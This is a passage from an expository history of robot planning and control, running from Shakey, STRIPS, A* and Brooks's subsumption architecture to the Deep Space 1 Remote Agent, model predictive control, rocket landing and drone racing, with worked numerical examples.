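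The car in these experiments learns from whatever data its driving happens to produce, as the self-tuning regulator did. In *First, Learn What You Don't Know* (2025), Davydov and colleagues took up the other half of Feldbaum's idea. They used the uncertainty in a learned vehicle model to choose informative manoeuvres, and gathered data from these before drifting a Toyota Supra. In their experiments, adapting the model only during the drift could be too late to prevent a spin.

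## Robots that plan and robots that react, 1966 to 1999

The controllers of Kalman and Åström keep a few measured quantities close to their targets. A robot that has to fetch a box from another room must also work out which actions to take and in what order. From 1966 to 1972 a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) studied this problem with a wheeled robot called Shakey. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), three members of the group, remarked that such errands can require quite complex planning, although people usually think they need little intelligence.

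Shakey was an electronics rack on motorised wheels, with a television camera and an optical range-finder on top and wire "cat-whiskers" around the base that detected collisions. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them. A large computer ran the programs and exchanged signals with the robot by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's reports on the second version of the robot, which dates from 1971. That version's programs followed a cycle that roboticists later called sense-plan-act. They turned camera pictures into a symbolic description of the rooms, searched for a plan that would work according to that description, and carried it out.

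### From camera pictures to statements

Shakey's programs described the world in predicate calculus, a formal language of logic, using statements such as INROOM(BOX1, R2), which means that box 1 is in room 2. The model for the main experiments began with 170 statements about doors, walls, rooms, objects and the robot itself. Some statements gave the probable error in Shakey's position, which the programs increased after every movement, much as a Kalman filter's variance grows between readings. When the error passed a set tolerance, the robot photographed a doorway or corner whose position was already in the model and used the picture to correct its estimate of its own position.

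Special-purpose routines converted pictures into statements. To locate a box, a routine pointed the camera at the box's approximate position and took a coarse picture. It erased everything above the line where the wall met the floor and divided the rest into regions. It identified the floor by scoring each region's area, shape, brightness and height in the picture, then chose the neighbouring regions most likely to be faces of the box. The corners where these faces met the floor gave the box's coordinates, because each floor point in the picture corresponds to only one place in the room.

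To suit these routines, the group painted the boxes red, grey or white, arranged the lighting to avoid most shadows and put dark moulding along the foot of the walls. Even so, a routine that searched for obstacles by detecting changes in brightness gave false alarms at steep camera angles because it picked up the texture of the floor tiles.

### A two-step STRIPS plan

Shakey's planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It represents each action by an operator, which consists of preconditions that must hold before the action, a list of statements that the action makes false, and a list of statements that it makes true. If M is the present set of statements, D the deletions and A the additions, the predicted model after the action is (M − D) ∪ A. Statements in neither list stay unchanged. The formula predicts the next state, as f(x, u) does in a numerical controller.

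In an example that Nilsson reprints, the robot is in room R1 and a box is in room R2. Door D1 connects R1 with R2, and door D2 connects R2 with R3. The goal is to have a box in R1, and there are two operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door d from room r to room s | Robot in r; d connects r and s | Robot in r | Robot in s |
| Push box b through door d from r to s | Robot in r; b in r; d connects r and s | Robot in r; b in r | Robot in s; b in s |

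STRIPS works backwards from the goal. It first tries to prove from the model that a box is in R1. The proof fails, but it would succeed if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1), and the push operator can add that statement. STRIPS therefore selects the push and makes its preconditions the next subgoal. The box is in R2 and D1 connects R2 with R1, so the only missing condition is that the robot must be in R2. Going through a door can achieve this, and the preconditions for going through D1 already hold. STRIPS applies that operator to the model, finds that the push is now possible, applies the push as well and proves the goal. The plan is:

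1. Go through D1 from R1 to R2.
2. Push BOX1 through D1 from R2 to R1.

When several operators might help, STRIPS explores a tree of alternatives. It accepts any plan that reaches the goal and does not look for the most efficient one.

### A* and the search for a path

The operators leave out geometry, so Shakey also needed a way to find paths around obstacles. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed the A* algorithm for this purpose and published it in 1968. For each place n that a path might pass through, A* computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the length of the best path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. The algorithm always extends the path with the lowest f.

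Suppose the robot can leave a room by two doors. The left door is 3 m away and the target is 9 m beyond it in a straight line, so the estimated total distance f is 12 m. The right door is 5 m away and the target is 5 m beyond it, so f is 10 m. A* tries the right door first, although the left one is closer. If the way beyond it is clear, the search ends with a 10 m path and never examines the left door. If an obstacle raises the total on the right to 13 m, A* returns to the left door, because a 12 m path might still exist there. As long as h, the estimated remaining distance, never exceeds the true one, the first complete path that A* selects is a shortest path.

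Hart recalls in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that prestigious journals rejected the paper. He suspects that the reviewers were mathematicians who found proofs about finite networks of little interest. For paths within a room, the 1971 version of Shakey used a simpler search that chose the path with the fewest straight legs, even if another path was shorter. This reduced both the computation and the time the robot took to follow the path.

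### How Shakey noticed that a plan had failed

Each operator had a matching routine that moved the robot, written as a table of conditions and actions. The program ran the action beside the first condition that held, then started again from the top. In the early design of the routine for going through a door, the robot drove through if it was in front of an open door, lined up if it was only near one, photographed the door if the model did not record whether it was open, and otherwise drove towards it. If a movement failed, the robot tried again, up to a default limit of three attempts for each line of the table.

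A program called PLANEX supervised the whole plan. For each step, it had a list of the facts that had to be true for that step and all later ones to succeed. After every action, it compared the lists with the model and ran the latest step whose list was satisfied. In the box example, if the robot fails to get through D1, PLANEX runs the first step again. If somebody has wheeled the robot into R2 and the model records this, PLANEX skips to the push. If the model shows that the box is now in R3, neither step will work, so PLANEX returns the problem to STRIPS, which can find a four-step plan through both doors.

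The SRI group planned a demonstration of this recovery and later filmed it. The task was to block a doorway with a particular box. STRIPS produced a general plan, with variables for the rooms and doors, to go through two doors and then push the box into place. On the way, Shakey came upon an unexpected box in front of the second door. One vision routine detected that the path was blocked, and another measured the new box and added it to the model. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would work with a different room and different doors, so Shakey took that route without STRIPS planning again.

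However, PLANEX checked its lists against the model, and the model could be wrong. The group had marked the room with the unexpected box as having unknown contents, so the programs looked for obstacles there. They did not look for obstacles in rooms marked as known. If a whisker touched something in one of those rooms, the vision routine treated the contact as an error in Shakey's estimated position and looked for a landmark to correct it. If somebody had just put a box there, the programs would at first have tried to correct the position estimate rather than the model's record of the room.

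### Slow robots and stale plans

Moravec (1998) writes in *Robot* that, on a very good day, Shakey could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours. In the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum guesses that Shakey never travelled a kilometre in total during its working life.

The Stanford Cart, Hans Moravec's robot of the 1970s, was a remotely controlled platform with a television camera. *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* reports that it moved 1 metre every 10 to 15 minutes. At each stop, the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive features in one picture, searched for them in the others and calculated their distances from how far they appeared to shift between pictures. It then planned a path around them, drove the Cart about a metre and started again. The path changed from stop to stop because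 the Cart followed commands imprecisely and new obstacles came into view. A 20-metre course took about five hours.

A plan describes the world as it was when the robot took the pictures. If a planner leaves 0.5 metres of clearance around every obstacle, and one obstacle is a person who can walk at 1.4 metres per second, the plan may be unsafe after 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 seconds. During a ten-minute pause, the person could walk 840 metres. A better search does not help, because a clearance of m metres lasts only m/v seconds against anything that moves at v metres per second. The Cart also had trouble outdoors because shadows that the program had chosen as features moved with the sun between stops.

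### Brooks's alternative

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought the arrangement itself was at fault and that faster computers alone would not fix it. He described an alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) and argued for it in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991).

In a sense-plan-act robot, vision feeds the model, the model feeds the planner and the planner feeds the motors. The robot cannot respond to anything new until every stage has finished, and a mistake at any stage spoils the result. If five stages each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time.

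Brooks also argued that the researchers had done the hardest part themselves. Once they had decided that the world consisted of boxes, doors and rooms, and had painted the boxes to match, a search program could do the rest. A robot in an ordinary office would have to decide for itself what was relevant, and Brooks thought this required most of the intelligence. As support, he noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that can move around and respond to their surroundings, but comparatively little time to get from those animals to human reasoning. The comparison is only suggestive, because how long evolution took to produce an ability does not necessarily show how hard that ability is to engineer.

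Brooks's remedy was to use the world "as its own model". A robot that senses its surroundings many times during a movement does not need a stored description of them, which could become outdated. Each set of short, fast connections from sensors to motors produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture because each new layer of behaviour uses the layers below and can override them.

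His first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors. The lowest layer treated every nearby object as the source of a repulsive force, added the forces together and steered in the direction of the total. A separate part of the same layer stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. This layer alone kept Allen away from walls and from people who approached it. The second layer chose a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third picked distant places and steered towards them.

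One layer overrides another by suppression, which replaces the messages on a connection. For example, the lowest layer might command a heading of 180°, directly away from a wall, when the second layer has chosen 90°. The second layer also receives the repulsive force, combines it with its own choice and sends, say, 135°. This message replaces the lowest layer's message at the input to the steering and blocks others from below for a fixed time, perhaps a second or two. If the second layer crashes, it stops sending messages, the suppression expires and the lowest layer regains the steering. The lowest layer's stop command travels on another connection, which the second layer does not touch. Brooks also used inhibition, which blocks a module's output without replacing it.

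Engineers could therefore build and test a complete simple robot before adding anything to it. Jonathan Connell took this approach further with Herbert, a can-collecting robot he built in Brooks's laboratory. Herbert's driving program brought it up to a drink can but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. As a result, a person could hand Herbert a can without any plan having to anticipate it.

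### Goals that need memory or foresight

Sensor readings are current, but they cover only what the sensors can reach. In the STRIPS example, a robot in R1 cannot sense that the box is in R2. An engineer could write a behaviour that sends the robot through D1 to look for boxes, but then the engineer has done the planning, and a new goal may need a new behaviour. STRIPS could take a new goal as a single statement, provided its operators covered the required actions.

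The philosopher David Kirsh developed this objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that much activity needs no central model, but listed activities that seem to require one, including taking precautions against future events, predicting what other agents will do and responding to things beyond the range of the senses.

Reactive robots also have trouble with some tasks entirely within sensor range. A robot that drives forward and turns away from whatever it meets can get trapped in a corner or dead end, because it chooses each action without considering the next. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a small robot that looks several steps ahead. The robot builds a simplified description of nearby obstacles from a laser scan, then runs a model checker, a program that searches the possible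 sequences of actions for one that violates a given claim. Here the claim is that no sequence gets past the obstacles, so any counterexample is a usable plan.

The robot did significantly better than a purely reactive one in dead ends and around free-standing obstacles. It ran the checker in real time on a low-powered computer, which weakens Brooks's argument that planning is too slow, at least for short plans. An earlier system for planning overtaking manoeuvres took about 3 seconds in all, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres. The check itself took only about 20 milliseconds, and the rest of the time went on preparing the model and passing messages between programs. The newer method assumes that obstacles do not move, and Chandler and colleagues say that it does not yet steer towards a goal.

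Brooks's position allowed for some memory. His 1986 list of future layers included one that would build a map and use it to plan routes. Around 1990 Maja Matarić, also at MIT, built a robot called Toto that stored landmarks in a network of behaviours and could find its way back to them. But Brooks objected to a central model through which every decision had to pass. In 1991 Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported that engineers adding more elaborate layers could not design them independently, because upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones.

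### Three layers at three speeds

By the early 1990s several groups had independently settled on similar designs, in which reactive and deliberative programs run at the same time and each handles the decisions it can make quickly enough. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), by Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes this compromise.

The bottom layer, the controller, contains feedback loops for tasks such as following a wall or moving to a point while avoiding collisions. Each cycle has to be short enough for stable control, typically hundredths or tenths of a second. The controller stores almost nothing about the past.

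The middle layer, the sequencer, chooses which loops to run and with what settings, typically every few tenths of a second to every few seconds. It can record, for instance, that the robot has already tried a door twice. Gat's rule was that the sequencer must not do computations that take long compared with how fast the situation changes, which usually excludes search.

The top layer, the deliberator, does the searching. A search may take seconds, minutes or hours, and the sequencer may switch behaviours several times before it ends. The deliberator's stored information includes predictions, which can go out of date, so the sequencer uses a plan as guidance and checks conditions as it proceeds.

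Shakey already had much of this. PLANEX and the tables of conditions served as a sequencer, and the robot stopped by reflex when a whisker touched something. But it had no layer that could keep it moving safely among people while STRIPS computed a plan.

Gat also wanted each behaviour to detect its own failures, a principle he called cognizant failure. It is impossible to write a door-crossing routine that always succeeds, but if a routine usually succeeds and reports when it hasn't, the sequencer can respond to the failure.

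### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let a system of this kind, the Remote Agent, control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technologies. The spacecraft was tens of millions of kilometres from Earth at the time. Engineers normally sent it detailed sequences of commands, but for the experiment they sent goals, such as taking pictures for navigation and running the ion engine for a certain time.

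A planner turned the goals into a schedule that had to respect constraints such as limited power and the need to point the spacecraft in the right direction before taking a picture. Where possible it gave ranges of start times, so that a small delay would not invalidate the rest of the schedule. Planning could take hours on the spacecraft's slow processor, so the system scheduled planning like any other activity. While one plan was running, the planner prepared the next, starting from the state it predicted the spacecraft would be in when the current plan ended.

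The executive was written in a language that Gat had designed. It broke each activity into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software, which ran the fast control loops. If an activity failed and the executive could not fix the problem, it put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

Livingstone, the third part, worked out the equipment's condition. Engineers had written a model of each component, listing its possible modes, such as on, off and stuck, and what the sensors should show in each. After every command, Livingstone compared the predicted readings with the actual ones. When they differed, it searched for the most probable set of modes that would explain the actual readings.

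Suppose the executive turns on a switch, but the switch's sensor still reads "off". If switches stick once in 100 commands and sensors fail once in 1,000, a stuck switch is ten times as likely as a failed sensor. But if the instrument behind the switch then starts sending data, the switch cannot be stuck off, and a failed sensor is the best explanation. Livingstone could also search for the least demanding commands that would restore the function the executive needed.

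Livingstone updated its record of which mode each spacecraft component was in, but its descriptions of the modes stayed fixed. In control terms, this is closer to state estimation than to learning new dynamics. It still affected later plans much as a corrected model would, because once Livingstone had diagnosed a stuck switch, the planner stopped scheduling activities that relied on that switch.

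The engineers tested the system with four simulated faults:

- The camera's power switch was stuck on. After repeated attempts to turn it off, the executive abandoned the plan, and the planner produced another that left the camera on.
- An electronics unit stopped responding, and the Remote Agent restored it with a reset.
- A sensor gave a false reading. Livingstone identified the sensor as the faulty part, and the system ignored it.
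- A small thruster for turning the spacecraft would not fire. The system switched to a control mode that did not need it.

The experiment began on 17 May. The next day, engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not shut off the ion engine at the planned time. Two processes inside the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. One process checked whether anything had changed and, if not, slept until the next change. Because the program was missing a lock, a change could come between the check and the sleep, and the process would miss it and never wake.

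In 1997, NASA researchers had used a model checker on another part of the executive and found an error of the same pattern. They had not used it on the faulty section that flew, and the deadlock had never appeared in extensive ground tests. The engineers judged the deadlock unlikely to recur, left the program unchanged and ran a shorter, six-hour scenario on 21 May, which met the remaining objectives of the test. The Remote Agent could diagnose a stuck thruster because its models covered thrusters, but they did not cover the executive's own software, so people on Earth had to find that fault.

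### Layers in current robot software

Shakey's hierarchy had physical actions at the bottom, planning above them and supervised execution at the top. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* describes this hierarchy as the model for many later robots, including the self-driving car Stanley. Modular driving software uses a similar division, and some laboratories now use a language model as the planner.

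Nav2, the standard navigation package for the open-source Robot Operating System, divides the work almost as Gat did. In its usual configuration, a planner, which can be a version of A*, recomputes the route about once a second. A controller sends speed commands about 20 times a second, and low-level motor controllers run faster still. Between the planner and the controller, a decision tree determines which to run and starts recovery actions, such as backing up or turning on the spot, when the robot gets stuck.

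The layers remain, but the upper ones have become much faster. Chandler and colleagues report that by October 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover had driven 90 per cent of a 32.1-kilometre journey on Mars by autonomous navigation, using a 133-megahertz processor. At the Stanford Cart's pace of 4 to 6 m an hour, the autonomous part of the journey would have taken 200 to 300 days of continuous driving. Engineers no longer have to confine a search to the top layer once it takes less time than one control cycle.

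## Re-solving the plan at every step: model predictive control from 1978

Process engineers put a search inside the control loop long before robot builders could, because a chemical plant changes slowly enough for the search to finish. One refinery controller of the 1970s needed a new command only every three minutes. *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (1978) describes this controller and several others. Richalet, Rault and colleagues waited to publish it until a number of complex installations had run for more than a year. Their method is an early form of model predictive control (MPC), which plans again over a moving horizon after every command.

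### Distillation columns and steam generators

The refinery controller ran a distillation column, which separates oil into lighter and heavier products. Two temperatures indicated product quality, and the controller influenced them by changing two outflows. It also had to keep a liquid level inside the column between fixed limits. The linear-quadratic regulator cannot include such limits.

Richalet and colleagues predicted each output as a weighted sum of past inputs:

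s(n) = a₁e(n − 1) + a₂e(n − 2) + … + a_N e(n − N)

The weights form an impulse response, which describes how the output reacts over time to a brief pulse in the input. The column's model had 12 such responses of 30 weights each. Engineers found the weights by adding small test signals to the plant's normal inputs, so they did not need equations for the chemistry.

At each sampling time, the computer measured the temperatures and calculated a gradual path from each one to its target. For example, if the temperature is 240 °C, the target is 250 °C and each step covers a fifth of the remaining gap, the first two points on the path are 242 and 243.6 °C. The computer then searched for future outflows that would keep the predicted temperatures close to these paths. Each outflow had a minimum, a maximum and a limit on how fast it could change. The computer applied only the first outflows in the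 sequence and repeated the calculation three minutes later.

The new controller cut the variance of the two temperatures to a quarter. Steadier temperatures save little by themselves, but they let a plant operate closer to its limits. If a temperature typically strays 4 degrees from its target, and operators set the target twice that distance from a limit, the target is 8 degrees from the limit. Cutting the variance to a quarter halves the typical deviation to 2 degrees, so the target can be 4 degrees from the limit. Richalet and colleagues estimated that operating closer to the limits gained the refinery $150,000 a year by letting it produce more of its most valuable product. On a column in a vinyl chloride plant, they estimated that a similar change saved about 15 per cent of the steam, worth $120,000 a year.

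They mostly avoided updating the model during operation. Identifying the weights would have required continual test signals, and a faulty instrument could corrupt the result in ways that a person would easily spot but a program would not. They preferred to revise the model about once a year and have an engineer inspect it first. They made an exception for a 250-megawatt steam generator because it responded more slowly at low load. Its controller lengthened the sampling period as the load fell, which kept the shape of the response nearly constant from sample to sample, and re-estimated only the strength of each response.

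At Shell Oil, Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker independently developed a similar method, dynamic matrix control, and presented it in 1979. Their model consists of step responses, which describe how an output reacts to a lasting change in an input. If p lists the outputs expected without further input changes and Δu lists the planned input changes, the predicted outputs are p + AΔu, where A is the "dynamic matrix" of step-response values. The controller chooses Δu by least squares, with a penalty on large changes. In the 1980s Shell engineers added exact limits by turning the calculation into a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. In a 2003 survey, Qin and Badgwell reported more than 4,500 industrial applications of MPC.

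### The optimisation problem and one cycle

In modern notation, an MPC controller chooses the commands u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimise

c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N)

subject to x₀ = x̂ and xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), as in the cart's loop, and to

- xₖ ∈ X and uₖ ∈ U, the limits on states and commands
- x_N ∈ X_f, a condition on the state in which the plan ends.

The horizon is N steps long. V_f is the terminal cost, a penalty on the final state, and the last condition is the terminal constraint. Both compensate for the plan stopping at step N while the system keeps running. The model f can be a set of physical equations or a learned world model.

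Consider a car that approaches a stop line at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 4 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop. The controller plans one second ahead in ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and its objective is to get as close to the line as it can at every step without exceeding 10 m/s. If d is the distance to the line, v the speed and b the braking command, the model is:

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − 0.1vₖ + 0.005bₖ

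vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − 0.1bₖ

The limits are d ≥ 0, 0 ≤ v ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 4. For now there is no terminal cost or constraint.

In one cycle, the controller estimates d and v from the sensors, solves for ten braking commands, sends the first to the brakes and discards the other nine. When the line is 30 m away, the best plan is not to brake at all. The car advances a metre, and the controller solves again from 29 m.

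The first plan that includes braking comes at 9 m, when holding 10 m/s for a full second would take the car over the line. That plan starts braking only after about 0.3 seconds, so its first command is still zero. At 8 m the only plan that meets every limit is full braking for the whole second, which brings the car to the line at 6 m/s. A tenth of a second later no plan meets the limits, and the car goes on to cross the line at 6 m/s with its brakes fully applied.

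The solver answered each of these problems correctly. The constraints required each plan to keep the car behind the line for one second, but not to leave the car able to stop afterwards.

### Terminal constraints and guaranteed feasibility

One repair is to require every plan to end at a standstill. But a car that brakes at 4 m/s² can lose only 4 m/s in one second, so this controller could never drive faster than 4 m/s. Designers can either lengthen the horizon to 2.5 seconds or use a weaker terminal constraint, under which the plan may end at any speed that leaves enough room to stop:

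d_N ≥ v_N²/8

With this constraint, the car starts braking at 13 m and stops at the line, because another 0.1 seconds at full speed would leave it only 12 m. The horizon is still one second, but the constraint accounts for the braking beyond it.

The constraint also ensures that if the problem has a solution at one step, it has one at the next. After the car carries out the first command, the nine remaining commands are still valid. They lead to a state from which full braking stops the car in time, so the controller can complete the plan by adding one step of full braking at the end. The solver may find a better plan, but this one is always available. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility.

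In a 2000 survey, David Mayne, James Rawlings and colleagues drew together two decades of such results and set out conditions that many earlier proofs shared. The designer needs a simple backup rule, here full braking, and a set of final states from which the rule respects all the limits and keeps the system inside the set. If the system must also settle at a target, the terminal cost must fall at each step under the backup rule by at least the cost of that step.

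The stability proof uses the same shifted plan. Let V(x) be the lowest cost the solver can achieve from state x. Dropping the first step removes its cost, and adding one step of the backup rule adds no net cost, so

V(next state) ≤ V(x) − c(x, u₀)

Since V cannot fall below zero, the cost of each successive step must shrink towards zero. If the target is the only state with zero cost, the system approaches it.

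The system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ with cost x² + u², used earlier to illustrate the linear-quadratic regulator, shows why the terminal cost matters. With a horizon of one step and no terminal cost, the best command is u = 0, because any other command adds u² to the cost and its benefit falls outside the horizon. The same is true at every later step, so the system never moves. Adding a terminal cost of 1.618x² changes the command to u = −0.618x, which is the regulator's long-run rule.

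If the motor accepts no command larger than 4 in magnitude, the solver starting from x = 10 chooses −4 and reaches 6. There the regulator's rule gives −3.7, which is within the limit, so the controller follows it. V falls from 174.2 to 58.2 in the first step, and this drop of 116 equals the step's cost, 10² + 4².

### When the road is slippery

These guarantees depend on the model being right. Suppose the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s², while the model still allows 4. The car needs 25 m to stop, but the controller starts braking 13 m from the line. Its first plan soon calls for braking that the tyres cannot deliver. Within 0.2 seconds the car is going too fast to meet the terminal constraint, so the solver finds no feasible plan. Even if it brakes fully from 13 m, the car crosses the line at 6.9 m/s.

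Correcting the model at this point does not save the car, because no plan can stop it in time. A corrected model would have helped at 25 m, but the controller would have needed evidence of the poor grip before then. Gentle braking provides little evidence, because a car that slows at 1 m/s² behaves almost the same whether its braking limit is 2 or 4 m/s². The controller therefore faces Feldbaum's problem of whether to act partly to gain information. Li and colleagues add that methods for estimating vehicle parameters online often fit recent observations too closely and are not guaranteed to reach the true values.

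Designers can instead plan for the worst grip they consider plausible, an approach called robust MPC. If that grip allows braking at 2 m/s², the car starts braking 25 m before the line on every road. If its sensors can detect the line only from 12.5 m, it must never exceed √(2 × 2 × 12.5) = 7.1 m/s. This protects the car on wet roads but slows it down on dry ones.

A guarantee is even harder to obtain in traffic, because the constraints depend on what other drivers do. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, used a solver to improve the plans of a learned driving program and rejected any plan that came too close to another vehicle's predicted path. When they checked only the most probable motion of each vehicle, no acceptable plan remained in 11.2 per cent of their test cases. Checking every motion with a probability of at least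 0.1 raised this to 22.6 per cent, so they kept the less cautious check. If no plan passes, the car follows a backup path along the centre of its route, with separate rules that limit its speed and apply the brakes. Hu and colleagues do not prove that the backup path is always safe. In simulation on 220 routes, their system reduced collisions from 117 to 97 and raised average route completion from 56 to 72 per cent.

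### From minutes to milliseconds

A controller could take three minutes to compute a command for a distillation column, but a legged robot can fall over in a fraction of a second. Solving became faster partly because processors improved and partly because engineers learned to write the problems in forms that computers can solve quickly.

The most useful property is convexity. In a convex problem, any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed, and an equal mixture never has a higher cost than the average of the two. A solver that keeps reducing the cost therefore cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The braking problem is convex, even with its terminal constraint. Steering around an obstacle is not convex, because the car can pass on the left or right, but the average of those two paths goes through the obstacle.

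For nonconvex problems, solvers usually approximate the problem around a guess, solve the approximation and use the result as the next guess. In MPC, the problem has barely changed since the previous cycle, so the old plan, shifted forward by one step, is a good first guess. Starting from it is called a warm start. Many controllers do only one round of improvement per cycle and continue in the next. But a warm start can keep a car committed to passing on the left after passing on the right has become better, so Hu and colleagues also try eight other starting plans, including braking and swerving.

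Speed also comes from the regular structure of the equations, in which each step connects only to its neighbours. In 2010 Yang Wang and Stephen Boyd used this structure to solve a problem with 12 states, three commands and 30 steps in about 5 milliseconds, fast enough to re-solve it 200 times a second. Mattingley and Boyd's program CVXGEN takes a description of a family of small convex problems and generates a solver for that family alone. The solver's code fixes the order of its arithmetic in advance and reserves no extra memory while running, so its timing is predictable.

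Some objectives have jumps or no usable slope, so downhill methods don't work on them. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Grady Williams and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed for a small rally car, uses random sampling instead. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, describe the steps. The controller adds random changes to its previous plan to make thousands of candidates, simulates each with the model and computes its cost Jₘ. It then averages the candidates Uₘ with weights that favour low costs:

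wₘ = exp(−Jₘ/λ) / Σᵢ exp(−Jᵢ/λ)

U* = Σₘ wₘUₘ

Suppose three candidates begin with braking commands of 4, 2 and 0 m/s² and have costs of 1, 2 and 5. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the controller brakes at 3.4 m/s². With λ = 0.1, the lowest-cost candidate gets nearly all the weight, so the controller brakes at almost 4 m/s². Averaging can fail when some good candidates pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, though a small λ makes this less likely.

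The simulations are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, Zhao and colleagues' MPPI controller took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 for a conventional gradient-based solver. On their drone's small onboard computer, MPPI was slower, taking 6.7 milliseconds compared with 3 to 4 for the conventional solver.

### MIT Cheetah 3 and rocket landing

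Jared Di Carlo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2018 that MPC could control the four-legged robot Cheetah 3. The solver chose the force each foot applied to the ground, and friction limited the sideways force for a given downward force. A full model of the legs would have been nonconvex, so the researchers treated the robot as a single rigid body and ignored the mass of its legs. They also fixed the footstep timing beforehand, so the solver did not have to choose which feet would be on the ground at each step.

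Each plan covered up to half a second ahead. The solver computed a plan in less than a millisecond and ran 20 to 30 times a second, while faster loops in the legs turned the planned forces into motor commands. Cheetah 3 trotted, bounded and galloped with the same controller settings and reached 3 m/s. The simple model was wrong in detail, but new measurements corrected the starting state before the model's errors could build up.

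Rocket landing raises a different difficulty because the problem is nonconvex. A large engine cannot burn below a certain thrust, so if the allowed thrusts are drawn as arrows from a common point, their tips form a ring. A weak push to the left and an equal push to the right are both allowed, but their average, zero thrust, is not.

Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen showed in 2007 how to avoid this for a Mars lander. They introduced an extra variable Γ, required the thrust T to satisfy ‖T‖ ≤ Γ, kept Γ between the engine's lower and upper limits, and calculated fuel use from Γ. The new problem is convex, but it allows thrusts below the engine's minimum. They proved that, under mild conditions, the solution that uses the least fuel always has ‖T‖ = Γ, so it also solves the original problem.

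In 2013 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Masten Space Systems tested the method on a small rocket called Xombie. During a flight, the onboard computer received a new landing site about three-quarters of a kilometre away and computed a path to it, and the rocket landed there. Lars Blackmore of SpaceX wrote in 2016 that the Falcon 9 booster used code from CVXGEN to solve its landing problem on board, and that the computation had to finish in a fraction of a second. SpaceX has not published how often the booster re-solves the problem. The company first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and has since landed hundreds.

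### Drone racing: a solver against a learned policy

An MPC controller searches while the machine moves, whereas a learned policy does its searching during training and then maps each observation directly to a command. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on racing drones, which have to fly through a series of gates as quickly as possible.

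Finding the fastest path for a full model of the drone takes hours, so the controllers that used MPC had to work with substitutes. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest flight in advance and then penalises distance from where the drone should be at each moment. Contouring control follows a path with no fixed timetable and balances progress along it against straying from it. The learned policy has no reference path. Reinforcement learning trained it with a reward for getting closer to the next gate:

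r(k) = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖

Here g is the centre of the gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. The drone lost 10 points for a collision and gained 10 for finishing the race.

Song and colleagues designed or trained all three controllers with a simple model of the drone. They tested the controllers in simulation from 50 random starting positions, first with that model and then with a more realistic one, and finally tested them on a real drone.

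| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

With the simple model, the learned policy was the slowest but the only one that always finished. The tracking controller used nearly all its available thrust to stay on schedule, so it had little left to recover from a disturbance. In earlier work, both types of MPC had flown this track reliably, but the tracking controller needed reduced thrust and took 6.12 seconds, while the contouring controller needed manual tuning and took 5.8 seconds.

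The policy's advantage could have come from a better way of optimising or from a better objective. To test the first explanation, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the same tracking cost that the MPC controller minimised. MPC achieved the lower cost on average in both simulators. To test the second, they trained two policies without randomising the drone's properties, one to track the reference and the other to make progress through the gates. The tracking policy failed in the realistic simulator, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate. They concluded that reinforcement learning outperformed MPC because it could optimise an objective closer to the task.

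A more powerful drone with a policy trained in ten minutes also flew faster laps than three professional pilots, including a former world champion, though it had nearly perfect position data from cameras around the arena. The evidence about objectives is narrower than the main comparison because Song and colleagues changed the objective only within reinforcement learning. They did not test an MPC controller with the gate-progress objective, which their solver could not handle.

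### Later results, 2025 and 2026

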